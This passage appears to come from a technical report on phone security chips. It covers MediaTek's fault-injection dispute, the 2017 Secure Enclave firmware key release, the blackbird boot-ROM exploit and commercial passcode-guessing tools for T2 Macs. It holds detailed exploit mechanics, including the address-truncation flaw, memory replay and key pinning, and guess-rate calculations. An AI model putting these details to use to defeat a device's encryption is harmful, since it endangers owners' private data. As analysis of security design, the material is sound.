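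Mitchell (2026), in *Critical MediaTek flaw lets attackers steal phone crypto*, calls CVE-2026-20435 critical, but Tenable's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026) rates it medium, at 4.6 out of 10. That score may not be MediaTek's own, because GCVE's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026) marks it as coming from a secondary source. The flaw gets the highest value for loss of confidential data, but its total score is lower because the attacker needs to have the phone. A flaw that did the same damage over a network would score 7.5, which counts as high.

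That reduction makes sense for comparing flaws across all kinds of computers, since the attacker has to get hold of each device. It is less helpful to someone who has lost a phone. Storage encryption and the guess limit exist mainly to protect lost or stolen phones, and a flaw that lets someone with a cable defeat that protection in 45 seconds is about as serious as a flaw can be.

### Whether a phone's chip should resist physical attacks

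MediaTek told Ledger that electromagnetic fault injection was out of scope for the MT6878. It compared the chip to standard microcontrollers and said it was for consumer products, "not for applications such as finance or HSMs" (hardware security modules, which are devices built specifically to protect keys). MediaTek added that products with higher security requirements, such as cryptocurrency hardware wallets, should have their own countermeasures.

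This position is defensible because sensors and duplicated circuits cost money and use power, and most thieves want to resell a phone rather than take it to a laboratory. An attacker also has to repeat the attack on each phone. Buyers of cheap handsets may not want to pay for protection against it.

Ledger replies that people often lose their phones or have them stolen, so makers can't reasonably ignore attacks on the hardware. It recommends keeping keys in a secure element, a separate chip designed and tested to resist physical attacks. Ledger profits from this advice, because its own products contain such chips and compete with wallet apps on phones. But that doesn't change what its experiments show an attacker can do, and MediaTek gives similar advice about hardware wallets in its reply. The two companies disagree about whether an ordinary phone also needs this protection.

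MediaTek's distinction between consumer products and finance is hard to apply to phones, because people use consumer phones for banking and payments. *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* notes that phones may soon also hold official identity documents in the European Union's planned digital wallet. Apple and Samsung have accepted at least part of the responsibility for defending against hardware attacks, and both Apple's Secure Enclave and Samsung's Knox Vault have circuits to detect fault injection. A phone maker that uses a MediaTek chip could add a secure element, but without one the phone has little protection against attacks that MediaTek has ruled out of scope.

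Software can also inject faults, even though fault injection is called a physical attack. Tang and colleagues caused faults on the Nexus 6 without touching it, so a remote attacker who had taken over Android could in principle have done the same. Intel excluded side channels from its security promises for SGX, its protected area for programs on PCs and servers, and Ryan notes that researchers then repeatedly used side channels to break it.

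A separate security chip would have stopped the cache attack, and Android's power settings wouldn't affect the chip's clock. The separation helps less against an attacker with a coil or a probe, where the result depends on how well the chip resists physical attack.

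## The release of a Secure Enclave firmware key in 2017

For the Secure Enclave's first three years, outsiders knew little about the software inside it, because Apple encrypts the firmware and had described it only in outline. Three researchers gave a detailed public account in 2016. In August 2017, a hacker known as xerub published a key that decrypts the Secure Enclave firmware of one iPhone model. The key made Apple's code readable but did not give access to anyone's data, though some news reports treated its release as a break of the Secure Enclave.

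### What researchers found in 2016

*Demystifying the Secure Enclave Processor*, a talk by Mandt, Solnik and Wang at the Black Hat security conference, described the enclave in the chips of the iPhone 5s, 6 and 6s. Until then, the only public information came from Apple, including a patent that gave a general overview.

The enclave's Arm core runs at roughly 300 to 400 MHz. Other cores of the same type on the chip do routine jobs, such as managing flash storage, and studying them helped the researchers understand the enclave's core. A hardware filter blocks the application processor from accessing the enclave's memory, even if an attacker has the highest level of privilege on that processor.

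The mailbox between iOS and the enclave carries messages of only eight bytes. The first byte selects an endpoint, the program or service that receives the message. The next three bytes hold a tag, a command and an optional parameter, and the last four hold data. Such short messages leave little room for malicious input, but iOS sends anything longer through shared memory. Of the eight endpoints the researchers listed for iOS 9, six used shared memory for both requests and replies, so they had to process long inputs from a phone that an attacker might control.

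The L4 kernel in sepOS offers programs only about 20 functions. Hardware drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs, and separate programs handle keys, credentials and fingerprints. This separation limits what an attacker gains from a flaw in any one program. But sepOS used a surprisingly simple rule for privileges, giving a program extra rights if its four-letter name was in capitals. An attacker couldn't exploit this by renaming a program, because Apple signs the firmware that contains the names.

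The researchers also checked whether sepOS had the usual defences against memory errors:

| Defence | What it does | sepOS in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Random memory layout | Hides the location of code and data | Absent |
| Stack cookie | Reveals that an input has overwritten a program's working data | Present, but always the letters "GARD" |
| Guard pages | Leave gaps in memory so that an overrun causes a crash | Present, except for each program's main stack |
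| Heap protection | Detects damage to the records of which memory is free | Absent |
| No-execute | Stops the processor from running data as code | Present |

Because the stack cookie was always "GARD", an attacker could include those letters in an oversized input and pass the check. The missing heap protection let an attacker change the addresses that a program uses to find free memory, and the fixed memory layout made it easy to choose useful addresses. Unlike sepOS, Qualcomm's TrustZone system, used in Android phones, already loaded its trusted applications at random positions.

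Mandt and colleagues called the hardware design "light years ahead of competitors", citing the memory filter, the encrypted memory and the few ways in. They concluded that sepOS was designed with security in mind but lacked basic protection against exploits. They also warned that the fingerprint program exposed a lot of code to attack. These findings did not include a working attack on the enclave. The missing defences would make a memory error easier to exploit, but an attacker would still have to find one.

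The researchers also criticised the hardware. The enclave shared its power manager and clock generator with the application processor, and they considered both open to attack, although nobody had shown that a clock attack like the later one on the Nexus 6 would work on an iPhone. They were also uneasy about settings in Apple's signed startup files that could lower a chip's security status. They warned in their slides that "One decent bug = game over", because the enclave's boot ROM, SEPROM, had few defences of its own.

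The researchers worked out part of SEPROM's behaviour without reading its code. They expected Apple to have reused the code that checks firmware files, and found similar code in iBoot, the iPhone's main bootloader, and in a small iOS program called seputil. Seputil still contained many of the original function names, which showed that the code relied on a library Apple had published as open source.

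The slides include reconstructed code from internal functions of sepOS itself and the exact position of the list of programs in the firmware file, so the researchers had probably seen decrypted firmware a year before xerub published the key.

### From the GID key to readable code

On 16 August 2017, xerub posted links on Twitter to the key and to two tools, img4lib and sepsplit. The img4lib tool decrypts the firmware file, and sepsplit separates the result into individual programs. NowSecure (2017), a mobile security company, tested the key and confirmed that it worked.

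The key worked on only one file, the firmware for the GSM model of the iPhone 5s running iOS 10.3.3, according to David Schuetz of NCC Group, whose analysis appears in TechTarget's *iPhone Secure Enclave firmware encryption key leaked*. Firmware Security's *Apple Secure Enclave Processor (SEP) firmware hacked* (2017) links to a list of keys for the same model.

Apple protects the file with two layers of encryption. The outer layer uses the enclave's GID key, which The iPhone Wiki's *GID Key* describes as a 256-bit AES key. The process works like this:

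1. Apple encrypts sepOS with a firmware key and a starting value, the IV.
2. Apple encrypts the firmware key and IV with the enclave's GID key. The result is called a keybag, and Apple puts it in the same file as the encrypted sepOS.
3. When the phone starts, the enclave's encryption hardware uses the GID key to decrypt the keybag.
4. The enclave uses the firmware key and IV to decrypt sepOS.

Steps 3 and 4 can be written as:

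firmware key, IV = decrypt(GID key, keybag)

sepOS = decrypt(firmware key, IV, encrypted sepOS)

The first calculation has to run on an iPhone 5s chip, because software can't read the GID key. Its result is 48 bytes long, 32 for the firmware key and 16 for the IV. Once xerub published it, anyone could do the second calculation on an ordinary computer.

### Why the key opened nothing else

Someone with the published key also has the keybag, so they know the same 48 bytes in both encrypted and decrypted form. This doesn't reveal the GID key, because AES is designed to keep its key secret even from someone with many such pairs, and nobody can try all 2^256 possible keys. Without the GID key, the keybags for other firmware versions stay encrypted. Apple was already testing iOS 11, so the decrypted version would soon be outdated.

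The release also revealed no UID key. Apple distributes the same encrypted firmware to all phones of one model, so a key that differs in every chip can't be used to encrypt it. Help Net Security's *Decryption key for Apple iOS Secure Enclave Processor firmware revealed* (2017) quotes Apple explaining that the enclave encrypts the data it saves with a key tied to the UID. An attacker who reads all of the sepOS code can learn how it uses that key but can't find the key's value there.

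The firmware key also didn't let anyone install altered firmware, because Apple encrypts and signs firmware separately. In *An analysis of iBoot's Image4 parser*, amarioguy (2025) explains that Apple signs a manifest, which lists a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each startup component. If an attacker removed the guess limit from sepOS and encrypted the altered version with the published key, the enclave could decrypt it, but its hash would no longer match the manifest.

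The attacker would then need a new manifest signed by Apple. *Untangling iOS PIN code security* (marcan, 2016) points out that forging one without Apple's private key is impossible unless the cryptography or the phone's checking code has a serious flaw.

### Reports that fingerprints were at risk

Some of the first news stories were alarming. Schuetz, in a post quoted in mjtsai's *iPhone Secure Enclave Firmware Key Found* (2017), lists claims that the release was destroying a key piece of iOS security and that users should watch for "Touch ID hacks". SecurityWeek's *Decryption Key for Apple's SEP Firmware Posted Online* warned that the release "could spell disaster", then explained that the enclave's overall security appeared unaffected.

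The release exposed no fingerprints, because the enclave stores fingerprint data in encrypted form on each phone and the firmware file contains only Apple's programs. According to MacRumors (2017), xerub suggested that attackers might use the key to study the enclave as it runs and eventually reach passwords and fingerprints. They would first have to find a flaw in the code, write an exploit for it and get the exploit onto someone's phone. xerub acknowledged that this would take a lot more work, and told Threatpost (2017) that the key wouldn't affect user data.

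The UID is permanent, though MacRumors also wrote that it changes every time the phone restarts. The key that changes is the temporary one for the enclave's memory. Apple's guide describes that key as "entangled" with the UID, which may have caused the confusion.

Apple's response was mostly anonymous. A source at the company told TechRepublic that access to the firmware "in no way provides access to data protection class information", meaning the keys that protect the owner's files. Apple planned no fix. A patch couldn't have made the published file unreadable again, and the release hadn't revealed any flaw in sepOS to repair.

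### How xerub could have obtained the key

xerub refused to explain how the key was obtained. Threatpost also asked whether xerub had found flaws in the enclave or warned Apple before publishing, and got no answer to either question.

Since software can't read the GID key, someone most likely got an enclave to decrypt the keybag and copied the result. They might have exploited a flaw to take control of the enclave, or used a development phone with looser restrictions. NewOSXBook, a site about Apple's operating systems, suggests that published keys for iBoot were probably obtained in similar ways. This doesn't show how xerub got the Secure Enclave key, and xerub may have received it from someone else.

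A more difficult method is to extract the GID key from the silicon. *Secure Key Extraction by Physical De-Processing of Apple's A4 Processor*, a US intelligence document, proposed this for the chip in the iPhone 4, which had no Secure Enclave. The fact that only one firmware key was published doesn't rule out this method, because someone with the GID key could have released just one of the keys it decrypts.

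How serious the release was depends on how xerub got the key. If xerub used a flaw in SEPROM, that flaw might have let attackers do much more than read firmware, and Apple couldn't have fixed it on existing phones. If the key came from a development phone, ordinary iPhones may have had no such weakness.

### Whether hiding the code protects users

xerub told TechRepublic that keeping the enclave a "black box" adds very little to its security and that public scrutiny would improve it in the long run. xerub also accepted that obscurity helps to some extent. Patrick Wardle, a researcher at the security company Synack, told Threatpost that he considers a system less secure if people can't audit it. Schuetz argued that if publishing the firmware directly weakened the enclave, the enclave "wasn't truly secure in the first place".

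Schuetz is right about the design, since the UID key protects data whether or not the code is public. But sepOS, like any complex program, may contain mistakes, and hiding the code makes them harder to find. One MacRumors reader argued that encrypting the firmware had given Apple four years to improve the deeper layers before attackers could study them. Apple hadn't made full use of that time, since three years after the enclave's introduction sepOS still lacked a random memory layout, which iOS had used since 2011.

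The A4 document is better evidence that encryption slows attackers down. It describes US intelligence agencies as highly dependent on a very small number of security flaws, which Apple eventually fixed. The agencies had to break into the phone through a software flaw before they could read the boot code. They wanted the GID key so that they could search the code for new flaws. Because every A4 chip shares that key, extracting it once would have let them develop attacks on the iPhone 4, the iPad and the iPod touch. The document describes a plan, so it doesn't show whether the extraction worked.

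This supports Apple's decision to encrypt firmware, but it also shows a drawback. An intelligence agency can afford to take chips apart and has good reason to keep quiet about the flaws it finds. Independent researchers are more likely to report flaws, but most can't afford such methods, so encryption excludes many of the people who would help Apple fix its mistakes. Samsung was able to fix its repeated-IV flaw because outsiders could read the compiled code and reported the mistake.

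Encryption also makes the enclave's security record harder to interpret. As with Huawei's TrustZone system, the small number of known flaws in sepOS is weak evidence that few exist.

The case for publishing code is strongest when its maker can update it. Apple can patch sepOS but not SEPROM, so publishing SEPROM could help attackers for years. xerub's key didn't expose SEPROM, which is built into the chip and isn't in the firmware file.

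It is unclear how much research the release led to. Anyone could now check the 2016 description against real code from an iPhone, and NowSecure expected both researchers and criminals to do so. But ISEC's *iOS Platform Security* (2026), a university lecture from Graz, still cites the 2016 talk as a source for the enclave's design, which is weak evidence that the release didn't produce a better-known public account. Apple later strengthened the enclave considerably, but it might have done so anyway, since the 2016 talk had already listed the missing defences.

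The release also didn't lead to a steady supply of keys. For one version of the iPhone 6's software, The iPhone Wiki lists the keys for iBoot and other startup programs, but gives the Secure Enclave key as "Unknown". The wiki is no longer updated, so it doesn't show any keys found since. Lisovets and colleagues later gained control over an iPhone 7's Secure Enclave, and an attacker with the same level of control could probably make it decrypt keybags for that model too.

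### What Apple still encrypts

Apple has gradually stopped encrypting most of its other system software. It stopped encrypting the iOS kernel with iOS 10 in 2016, which led xerub to ask whether Apple was less confident about sepOS. In 2024, it began releasing iBoot unencrypted as well. Hector Martin (marcan), an Asahi Linux developer, commented that "The only remaining encrypted component is SEPOS".

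Apple still encrypts the Secure Enclave's firmware in 2026. Asahi Linux's *Introduction to Apple Silicon* lists this firmware as encrypted on current Macs and iBoot as plaintext. In October 2025, amarioguy described Secure Enclave firmware files that contain keybags, so the scheme from 2017 is still in use.

amarioguy's work shows what researchers can do with readable firmware. The study traces step by step how iBoot on an iPhone 16 Pro Max checks a startup file. iBoot and SEPROM share the library that reads these files, so the study also reveals something about code in the enclave that outsiders can't easily read. Mandt and colleagues had used the same approach in 2016.

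Apple does publish a readable sepOS for one product. In June 2024, it announced *Private Cloud Compute*, which processes AI requests on Apple's own servers, and these also contain Secure Enclaves. Apple promised to publish the servers' software, including sepOS and iBoot in plaintext, so that researchers could check its privacy claims. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (October 2024) introduced a simulated server that runs on a Mac and includes a virtual Secure Enclave. Apple said this allowed research on the enclave "for the first time", although outsiders had studied it in 2016 without Apple's help. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) repeated the commitment to publish all the service's software as Apple extended the service to Google's data centres.

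Apple has therefore accepted, at least for its servers, that outsiders can read sepOS without putting users' data at risk. The server version probably shares much of its code with the iPhone version, since Apple says its servers and iPhones use the same hardware security technologies. But a server has no fingerprint sensor or face scanner, so its sepOS may well leave out the biometric program, which Mandt and colleagues considered one of the parts most exposed to attack.

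## The blackbird exploit of the Secure Enclave's boot code

In July 2020, Team Pangu, a group of iPhone security researchers, presented a flaw in SEPROM, the boot ROM of Apple's Secure Enclave. The exploit for it, known as blackbird, let someone holding an affected device run their own code on the enclave. The firmware key published in 2017 had not made this possible. The iPhone Wiki's *blackbird Exploit* lists the affected chips as the A8, A9 and A10, which Apple used in the iPhone 6, 6s and 7, and the T2, which it built into Macs with Intel processors.

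An attacker who controlled the enclave could remove its limit on passcode guesses. The UID key stayed secret, so the attacker still had to make every guess on the device.

### How the Secure Enclave starts

The Secure Enclave can't start without help from the application processor. Mandt and colleagues found that SEPROM has only about 4,096 bytes of private working memory. The enclave's operating system, sepOS, needs far more, so the enclave uses part of the phone's ordinary memory. The application processor marks out a region for it, called TZ0, and the memory controller should then block the rest of the chip from reading or changing it.

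The two processors start the enclave in these steps:

1. The application processor starts the enclave, which runs SEPROM and waits for messages.
2. The application processor's bootloader, iBoot, writes the boundaries of TZ0 into hardware registers that both processors can read. It locks the registers against further changes and tells SEPROM to continue.
3. SEPROM checks that the registers are locked and that the boundaries are correct. If either check fails, it refuses to go on.
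4. SEPROM generates a random key and starts encrypting what it writes to TZ0.
5. The application processor sends a copy of sepOS. SEPROM copies it into TZ0, checks Apple's signature, and runs it.

The third step matters because an attacker may already control the application processor. SEPROM can't set the boundaries itself, so it must check that the application processor set them properly. Otherwise the application processor could keep its access to TZ0 and interfere with sepOS after SEPROM had checked the signature.

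### How SEPROM checked the wrong address

The flaw was in the third step. *Prove that I had blackbird :)* (littlelailo, 2020), a short public note, explains it. The registers hold 32 bits each, so Apple shortened every address by dropping its last 12 bits. In hexadecimal, which the prefix 0x indicates, each digit stands for four bits, so this removes the last three digits. For example, to protect the memory from 0x1000000 to 0x2000000, iBoot stores 0x1000 and 0x2000. This loses no information as long as the dropped digits are always zeros.

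Before checking the boundaries, SEPROM reversed this by shifting the stored value left by 12 bits, which multiplies it by 4,096. The result can be up to 44 bits long, but the enclave's processor works with 32-bit numbers, so SEPROM lost bit 20 of the stored value (counting from zero) and every bit above it.

According to The iPhone Wiki, the memory controller appears to convert the stored value to a 64-bit number before shifting it, so it keeps these bits. The two calculations are:

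SEPROM's address = (stored value × 4,096) mod 2^32

memory controller's address = stored value × 4,096

Suppose that the region should start at 0x80000000. An attacker can change one bit of the stored value and get different results from the two calculations:

| Stored value | Address SEPROM checks | Address the memory controller protects |
|---|---|---|
| 0x80000 (expected) | 0x80000000 | 0x80000000 |
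| 0x180000 (altered) | 0x80000000 | 0x180000000 |

SEPROM reads the region's start address as 2 gigabytes, which is correct, and places sepOS there. But the memory controller protects a region that starts at 6 gigabytes, so the application processor can still read and write the memory the enclave is using.

Locking the registers didn't help, because the attacker could lock the altered value. SEPROM could have avoided the mistake by comparing the stored value directly with the expected one, as littlelailo pointed out. The values 0x80000 and 0x180000 are different before the shift.

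In littlelailo's account, SEPROM's shift goes up, which explains the flaw. The iPhone Wiki gives the direction as right, or down, but that can't be correct, since a downward shift would discard the lowest bits and keep bit 20. The exploit's name also fits an upward shift, since littlelailo says it refers to the Blackbird jet, which flew so high that nobody could see it.

When Mandt and colleagues warned about SEPROM in 2016, they thought an attacker could get in mainly through the code that reads signed firmware files or by attacking the hardware. Blackbird used neither route. The researchers' slides listed the memory check as a startup step but described only the part that makes sure the registers are locked.

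### Why encryption didn't protect the memory

The enclave encrypts its memory, so access to TZ0 did not immediately let an attacker read or change sepOS. The encryption works on 16-byte blocks and mixes in each block's address, so the same data encrypts differently at different addresses. Without the key, an attacker can't create a block that decrypts to a chosen instruction.

However, the attacker can copy an encrypted block and later put it back at the same address, where the enclave decrypts it to its earlier contents. This replay attack is dangerous during startup because SEPROM checks the signature on sepOS once and then runs the copy in memory. If the attacker can restore older blocks after the check, the enclave may run code that SEPROM did not approve.

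Accounts differ on whether these chips also checked the integrity of their memory. Mandt and colleagues reported that the enclave did not validate its memory, so anyone who could tamper with the memory could corrupt any block. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* says that the A8, A9, A10 and T2 all encrypt memory and authenticate it by storing a tag with each block. The researchers' 2016 talk covered the A7 to the A9, but Apple's list begins with the A8, so they may have been describing the A7.

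Authentication tags would have stopped an attacker from corrupting blocks at random, but not from restoring an old block together with its old tag. Apple did not add protection against such replays until the A11.

The enclave makes a new random key at each start, which should at least have limited the attack to a single session, because blocks recorded under an old key become useless. On the A8 and A9, attackers could get around this by forcing the enclave to use the same key every time, which The iPhone Wiki calls key pinning. This may have been possible because SEPROM, according to the 2016 talk, stored the random number it used to make the key in TZ0 before turning on encryption, and blackbird left TZ0 open to the application processor.

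With the key pinned, an attacker needs validly signed sepOS only once, to record the necessary blocks, and can reuse those blocks at every later start. On the A10 and T2, SEPROM keeps the random number on its stack, where blackbird can't change it. The key therefore differs at each start, and the attacker has to begin with validly signed sepOS and record new blocks every time.

### What the attacker needed first

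Blackbird works only while the enclave is still running SEPROM, so malware that takes over iOS runs too late to use it. The attacker has to control the application processor before it sets the boundaries of TZ0. In practice, attackers did this with checkm8, a 2019 exploit for the application processor's boot ROM, although a flaw in iBoot could also work.

To use checkm8 and blackbird, an attacker needed physical possession of the device and had to restart it and connect it to a computer by cable. The exploits left the permanent boot code unchanged, so the attacker had to repeat them whenever the chip restarted.

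In 2013, the security company Trail of Bits used a boot ROM exploit to guess passcodes quickly on iPhones without a Secure Enclave. Its *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) explained that the enclave had since added counters and delays that checkm8 didn't remove. Control of the application processor was therefore no longer enough to guess passcodes quickly. Blackbird gave attackers control of the processor that enforced the counters and delays on the chips it affected.

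### From a conference talk to public tools

Team Pangu presented the flaw at MOSEC, a mobile security conference, at the end of July 2020. In August, Luca Todesco, a member of the checkra1n jailbreak team, posted photographs showing code running in SEPROM on an iOS device and on a Mac with a T2 chip. iDownloadBlog's *Luca Todesco teases SEPROM code execution with checkra1n* (2020) quotes him as writing that "all roots of trust in currently shipping T2 Macs are compromised".

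littlelailo's note appeared on 21 August, three weeks after Pangu's talk. Its title presents it as proof that littlelailo found the flaw independently, and littlelailo had reverse-engineered the A10's version of SEPROM. The note's date can't establish who found the flaw first, but independent discovery is still plausible, and it would mean that other people could have known about blackbird before the public did.

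The first practical use of blackbird was jailbreaking, which lets owners install software that Apple hasn't approved. iOS 14, released in September 2020, added a defence to sepOS for the A10 and later chips. The enclave would crash the phone if it received a request to decrypt the owner's data after someone had started the phone in firmware recovery mode, which checkm8 requires. checkra1n's developers announced that they couldn't easily get around this with checkm8, but that blackbird let them take control of the enclave on the A10 and switch the defence off.

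iDownloadBlog reported that a later tool, Limefix Blackbird SEP Utility, used the same flaw to install older software on devices with the A9 chip, such as the iPhone 6s. An owner might downgrade an old phone to make it faster or easier to jailbreak, but an attacker could use the downgrade for a rollback attack.

### What changed for Macs with the T2 chip

Apple put the T2 chip in Intel-based Macs sold from late 2017 onward. It is a modified A10 with its own application processor and Secure Enclave. The application processor runs bridgeOS, an operating system that manages the keyboard, the storage and the Mac's secure startup. The enclave runs sepOS and handles the keys for FileVault, Apple's disk encryption.

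Much of the press coverage treated the T2 and the enclave inside it as the same thing. *Crouching T2, Hidden Danger* (2020), a widely read analysis by the Belgian security firm ironPeak, called the T2's operating system sepOS, and ITPro's *Apple's T2 security chip has an "unpatchable" vulnerability* repeated the error. *NOTES*, a list of corrections to ironPeak's post, points out that the T2 contains the enclave. The difference matters because checkm8 and blackbird gave an attacker control of different parts of the chip.

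With checkm8 alone, an attacker could control bridgeOS. ironPeak warned that the attacker could then record what the owner typed, including the FileVault password, and approve any macOS kernel extension. A firmware password, which is meant to stop a stranger from starting the Mac in unusual ways, gave no protection because the T2 starts before anyone can type the password.

Blackbird also gave attackers control of the enclave. ironPeak wrote that they needed this to get past a check that crashes the T2 when someone tries to decrypt data in recovery mode. That is probably a mistake, since Apple left the T2 out when it added this check to iOS 14, according to checkra1n's announcement. More importantly, control of the enclave let an attacker guess the FileVault password without the enclave's limits on guessing.

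Apple (2018) describes those limits in its security overview of the T2. The enclave allowed 30 wrong passwords when the Mac started, with no delay for the first 14 and then waits that grew from one minute to one hour, so 30 guesses required almost six hours of waiting. macOS Recovery allowed another ten, and other recovery methods allowed more, up to a total of 90. After that, the enclave would no longer decrypt the disk.

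FileVault mixes the owner's password with the UID key, so an attacker who controlled the enclave still needed the password to decrypt the disk. Apple says that when FileVault is off, the T2 still encrypts the disk but protects the key with the UID key alone, so there is no password to guess. iDownloadBlog's suggestion that a hacker could do basically whatever they wanted with a Mac's data was therefore exaggerated for owners who used FileVault with a strong password, but closer to the truth for those who had never turned it on.

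The severity also depended on whether the attacker kept the Mac or returned it. A thief who keeps it has to guess the password, but someone who tampers with it in a hotel room and returns it may only need to wait for the owner to type the password. ironPeak added that the T2 keeps running when the Mac is switched off, so altered bridgeOS could probably survive an ordinary shutdown. The firm advised owners who suspected tampering to reinstall bridgeOS from another computer.

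Some researchers thought the warnings went too far. Will Strafach, a security researcher and former jailbreak developer, agreed that someone with physical access could run any code on the T2, but considered the further consequences less clear (as reported by Moren, 2020). At that point nobody had publicly demonstrated password guessing against FileVault on a T2 Mac, and the corrections to ironPeak's post described such an attack only as likely.

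### How fast commercial tools could guess

That demonstration came in early 2022, when Passware, a maker of password-recovery software, began selling an add-on for T2 Macs. Passware limited sales to police, other government bodies and companies with a justifiable need, and checked each order by hand. An investigator using the add-on connects the Mac to another computer by cable and also needs a copy of the Mac's encrypted disk.

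The tool makes its guesses on the Mac's own T2 chip, at an average of 10 to 20 passwords per second according to Passware. AppleInsider gave the speed as 15 per second. At that rate, the time to try every possible password would be:

| Password | Possible passwords | Time at 15 guesses per second |
|---|---|---|
| Six digits | 1,000,000 | 19 hours |
| Six lowercase letters | 309 million | 8 months |
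| Six lowercase letters and digits | 2.2 billion | 4.6 years |
| Eight lowercase letters and digits | 2.8 trillion | 6,000 years |

These figures apply only to random passwords. Lovejoy, of the news site 9to5Mac, wrote that a more typical password could be cracked in as little as ten hours. The tool can try about 540,000 passwords in that time, enough to cover a large list of common words and popular passwords.

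Apple's target of 80 milliseconds per guess allows 12.5 guesses per second. ElcomSoft's *Behind the iPhone 5 and 5c Passcode Cracking* (2020) reported 13.6 per second on an iPhone 5, which has no Secure Enclave to enforce delays. Passware's tool runs at a similar speed, so it had evidently removed the guess limit without extracting the UID key.

Press reports described the flaw behind the T2 add-on as newly discovered, although blackbird had been public for a year and a half. Passware probably used blackbird, because the enclave enforces the limit on password attempts and blackbird was the known way to control the enclave. The company may instead have found another flaw that gives the same control.

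Passware also sells a tool for iPhones with chips up to the A10. It is much slower than the T2 add-on. According to Passware, it tries from dozens of passcodes per minute to dozens per hour, depending partly on the iOS version. If "dozens" means 36, trying every four-digit code would take between five hours and 12 days, and every six-digit code between 19 days and three years. A six-digit code may therefore still give some protection, though an investigator who keeps the phone can wait that long.

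Blackbird was enough to remove these devices' limit on passcode guesses because nothing outside the enclave counted them. The devices store the enclave's permanent data on a simple memory chip, which Apple says has no dedicated security features and can't enforce a maximum number of attempts, unlike the separate storage chip in newer iPhones. Whoever controlled the enclave's software could therefore ignore the count, which presumably also disabled the option to erase an iPhone after ten wrong passcodes.

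### Why Apple could not repair it

SEPROM, like the application processor's boot ROM, is permanent. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, says the boot ROM's permanence is why no firmware update can fix checkm8. An attacker with an affected device can therefore use two permanent flaws in sequence. If the first flaw had been in iBoot, Apple could have fixed it and blocked the route to SEPROM.

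Apple could still add defences to software that runs later, as it did with iOS 14. But SEPROM runs before sepOS, so an attacker who controls the enclave at that stage can remove a defence from sepOS before it takes effect. This is how checkra1n's developers planned to deal with the new check on the A10.

The A10 and T2 had one hardware defence that might have helped, but it relied on SEPROM itself. SEPROM calculates a fingerprint of sepOS and locks it in a register, and the enclave can create keys that depend on both this fingerprint and the UID key. If an attacker alters sepOS, the fingerprint should change and the keys should no longer work. However, an attacker who exploits SEPROM, or replaces parts of sepOS after SEPROM has measured it, could presumably leave the correct fingerprint in place. In the A13, Apple moved the fingerprint calculation to a separate component, the Boot Monitor,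 which it says should keep the keys safe even if SEPROM has a flaw.

Apple said little in public about the T2. ironPeak wrote to the company in August 2020 and four more times in September, copying Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, on the last message. It received no answer and published its analysis on 5 October.

ironPeak expected Apple to release a revised T2, perhaps based on the A12, in new Intel Macs later that year. ITPro reported this guess as if such Macs already existed. Passware's list suggests that the revision never came, since the company says its add-on works on all Macs with a T2, including the 27-inch iMac from 2020. Owners of these Macs can protect a lost or stolen machine with FileVault and a long, random password, but they can remove the flaw only by replacing the computer.

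## iPhones whose main processor was broken but whose Secure Enclave was not

With checkm8 and blackbird, an attacker could control both the application processor and the Secure Enclave of an iPhone 7. The next three generations of iPhone chips, the A11, A12 and A13, have public exploits for the application processor, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published one for the Secure Enclave. The A11, from 2017, contains the flaw that checkm8 uses. In June 2026, the security company Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit for the boot ROM of the A12 and A13. These three chips show what a separate security processor can still protect after an attacker controls the main one.

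| Chip | iPhones | Public exploit for the main boot ROM | Public exploit for the Secure Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | 7 | checkm8 | blackbird |
| A11 | 8, X | checkm8 | None known |
| A12 | XR, XS | usbliter8 | None known |
| A13 | 11, SE (2020) | usbliter8 | None known |
| A14 to A18 | 12 to 16 | None known | None known |

On the A11, A12 and A13, a thief with these public tools still can't remove the limit on passcode guesses. Without the passcode, most of the owner's data stays encrypted.

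### Why A11 jailbreakers had to remove their passcodes

*iOS Forensic Toolkit 8.0 Now Official*, an announcement from the forensic software maker Elcomsoft, says that checkm8 can't break the passcode. But an investigator who already knew the passcode could use checkm8 to start the phone with altered software, unlock the data and copy it.

The iOS 14 check also blocked this. It crashes the phone if someone tries to decrypt the owner's data after a start in device firmware update (DFU) mode, a repair mode in which the boot ROM accepts software over a cable. Checkm8 needs this mode. When checkra1n's developers announced that blackbird could switch off the check on the A10, they didn't know whether it would also work on the A11.

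Two months later, checkra1n 0.12.0 offered only a partial answer. Its release notes list official support for the A10 on iOS 14 but "limited support" for the A11, through an option called "Skip A11 BPR check". BPR stands for boot progress register, a set of hardware flags that record which startup modes the phone has entered. iDownloadBlog's *Checkra1n v0.12.0 released, supports A10(X), iOS 14.1 & 14.2, and more* explains that only A11 phones had to be used without a passcode.

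When the phone starts through DFU mode, the enclave disables the keys that decrypt user data, according to Elcomsoft's *The Implications of Resetting the Screen Lock Passcode in iOS Forensics*. If the owner had removed the passcode during a normal start, the phone no longer relied on those keys, and the jailbreak could go ahead.

Apple describes a hardware feature that probably produces this effect. The enclave's encryption engine derives other keys from the UID key, and since the A10 the calculation has included "seed bits" that can be locked:

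derived key = f(UID key, seed bits)

If the seed bits differ between a normal start and a DFU start, the derived keys differ too, and the key from the DFU start can't decrypt the owner's data. Apple says it uses the seed bits to deny access to password-protected data in DFU mode.

A thief can't use the jailbreakers' workaround of removing the passcode, because iOS asks for the current passcode first. But once the owner has removed it, anyone who picks up the phone can read what is on it.

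Apple tightened the rule again in iOS 16, the last major version for the iPhone 8 and X. Katalov (2022) reports in *iOS 16* that removing the passcode no longer helped if the owner had set one at any time after initial setup. Elcomsoft had an A11 tool ready days before the release, but a last-minute change to sepOS broke it. The change also stopped investigators from extracting the small amount of data that had been available before the first unlock.

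Jailbreak developers found that the rule was slightly narrower than Katalov described. According to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 16.x support added to palera1n jailbreak for checkm8-susceptible devices*, owners who removed their passcode before upgrading from iOS 15 could still use palera1n, another jailbreak based on checkm8. Those who upgraded with a passcode had to erase the phone first. The new protection therefore seems to begin when a phone with a passcode runs iOS 16.

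The iPhone 7 and 8 both have the checkm8 flaw, and both received the iOS 14 check. Jailbreakers got past the check on the iPhone 7 but not on the iPhone 8, where they had no way into the enclave.

It should also protect an owner whose phone someone has tampered with and returned. The altered software could wait for the owner to type the passcode, but the request to decrypt the data would then crash the phone. Because checkm8 doesn't survive a restart, the phone would then start with Apple's own software.

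### How usbliter8 breaks the A12 and A13

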